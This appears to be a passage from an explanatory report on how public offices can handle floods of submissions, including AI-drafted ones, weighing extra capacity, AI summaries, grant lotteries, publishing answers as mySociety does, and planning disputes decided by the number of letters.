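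At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, 345,000 words take about 24 hours to read. If the 45 days is realistic, most of that time must go on opening, recording and sorting thousands of separate submissions, which average only 94 words each. Software can do much of that work without judging anyone's argument. The fans seem to have been real people who liked go-karts, so a filter for attackers would not have helped.

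More staff or better software would help an office handle any surge of honest requests, including one from inside its own institution. The lawyers who draft bills for the US House of Representatives received 72% more requests in the first sixty days of the current Congress, and say they now spend longer tidying AI-written drafts from members' staff than they would starting afresh. If a campaign meant to exhaust the office, extra capacity would only delay the campaign's success, because it could increase its output more cheaply than the office could hire. AI could read submissions fast enough to keep up, but the law often restricts automated decisions, and the office would have to trust summaries it had no time to check.

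Random selection is another way to ration fairly. The British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, scores grant applications and then chooses partly at random among those above a cutoff, according to mySociety. Assessors don't have to make fine distinctions between good proposals, and applicants gain nothing by polishing theirs beyond the cutoff.

A lottery is easy to exploit with false identities. If 400 qualifying applications compete for 100 grants, someone who submits one has a 25% chance of winning, while someone who submits ten under different names has about a 95% chance of winning at least once. Random selection also suits only some decisions. A regulator that read a random 1,000 of 10,000 comments would learn a good deal about the common views, but would have only a one-in-ten chance of reading the single comment that explained why a valve would fail.

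mySociety's website WhatDoTheyKnow publishes information requests and their replies online, so the next person with the same question may not need to ask. FixMyStreet, its site for reporting potholes and similar problems, reduces duplicate reports in the same way. mySociety calls this kind of demand self-regulating because each answered request removes the need for some later ones. An office can therefore make asking easier and still end up with less work.

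Publication works for information that is useful to more than one person. A ruling on somebody's disability benefit is private and settles only that case, though published statistics could show that an office keeps making the same mistake and ought to correct it for everyone. Publication also would not stop a group that wanted to tie up the staff, because the group could ask for a different document each time.

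In planning disputes, one side usually wins at the other's expense, and mySociety thinks making letters easier to write will only lead both sides to send more. It sees a warning sign when officials judge how strongly people feel by the number of letters, and recommends replacing the contest with a process that looks for an outcome everyone can accept. A developer with enough at stake might still prefer the contest, but if officials stopped giving weight to the number of letters, neither side would gain anything by sending ten thousand.
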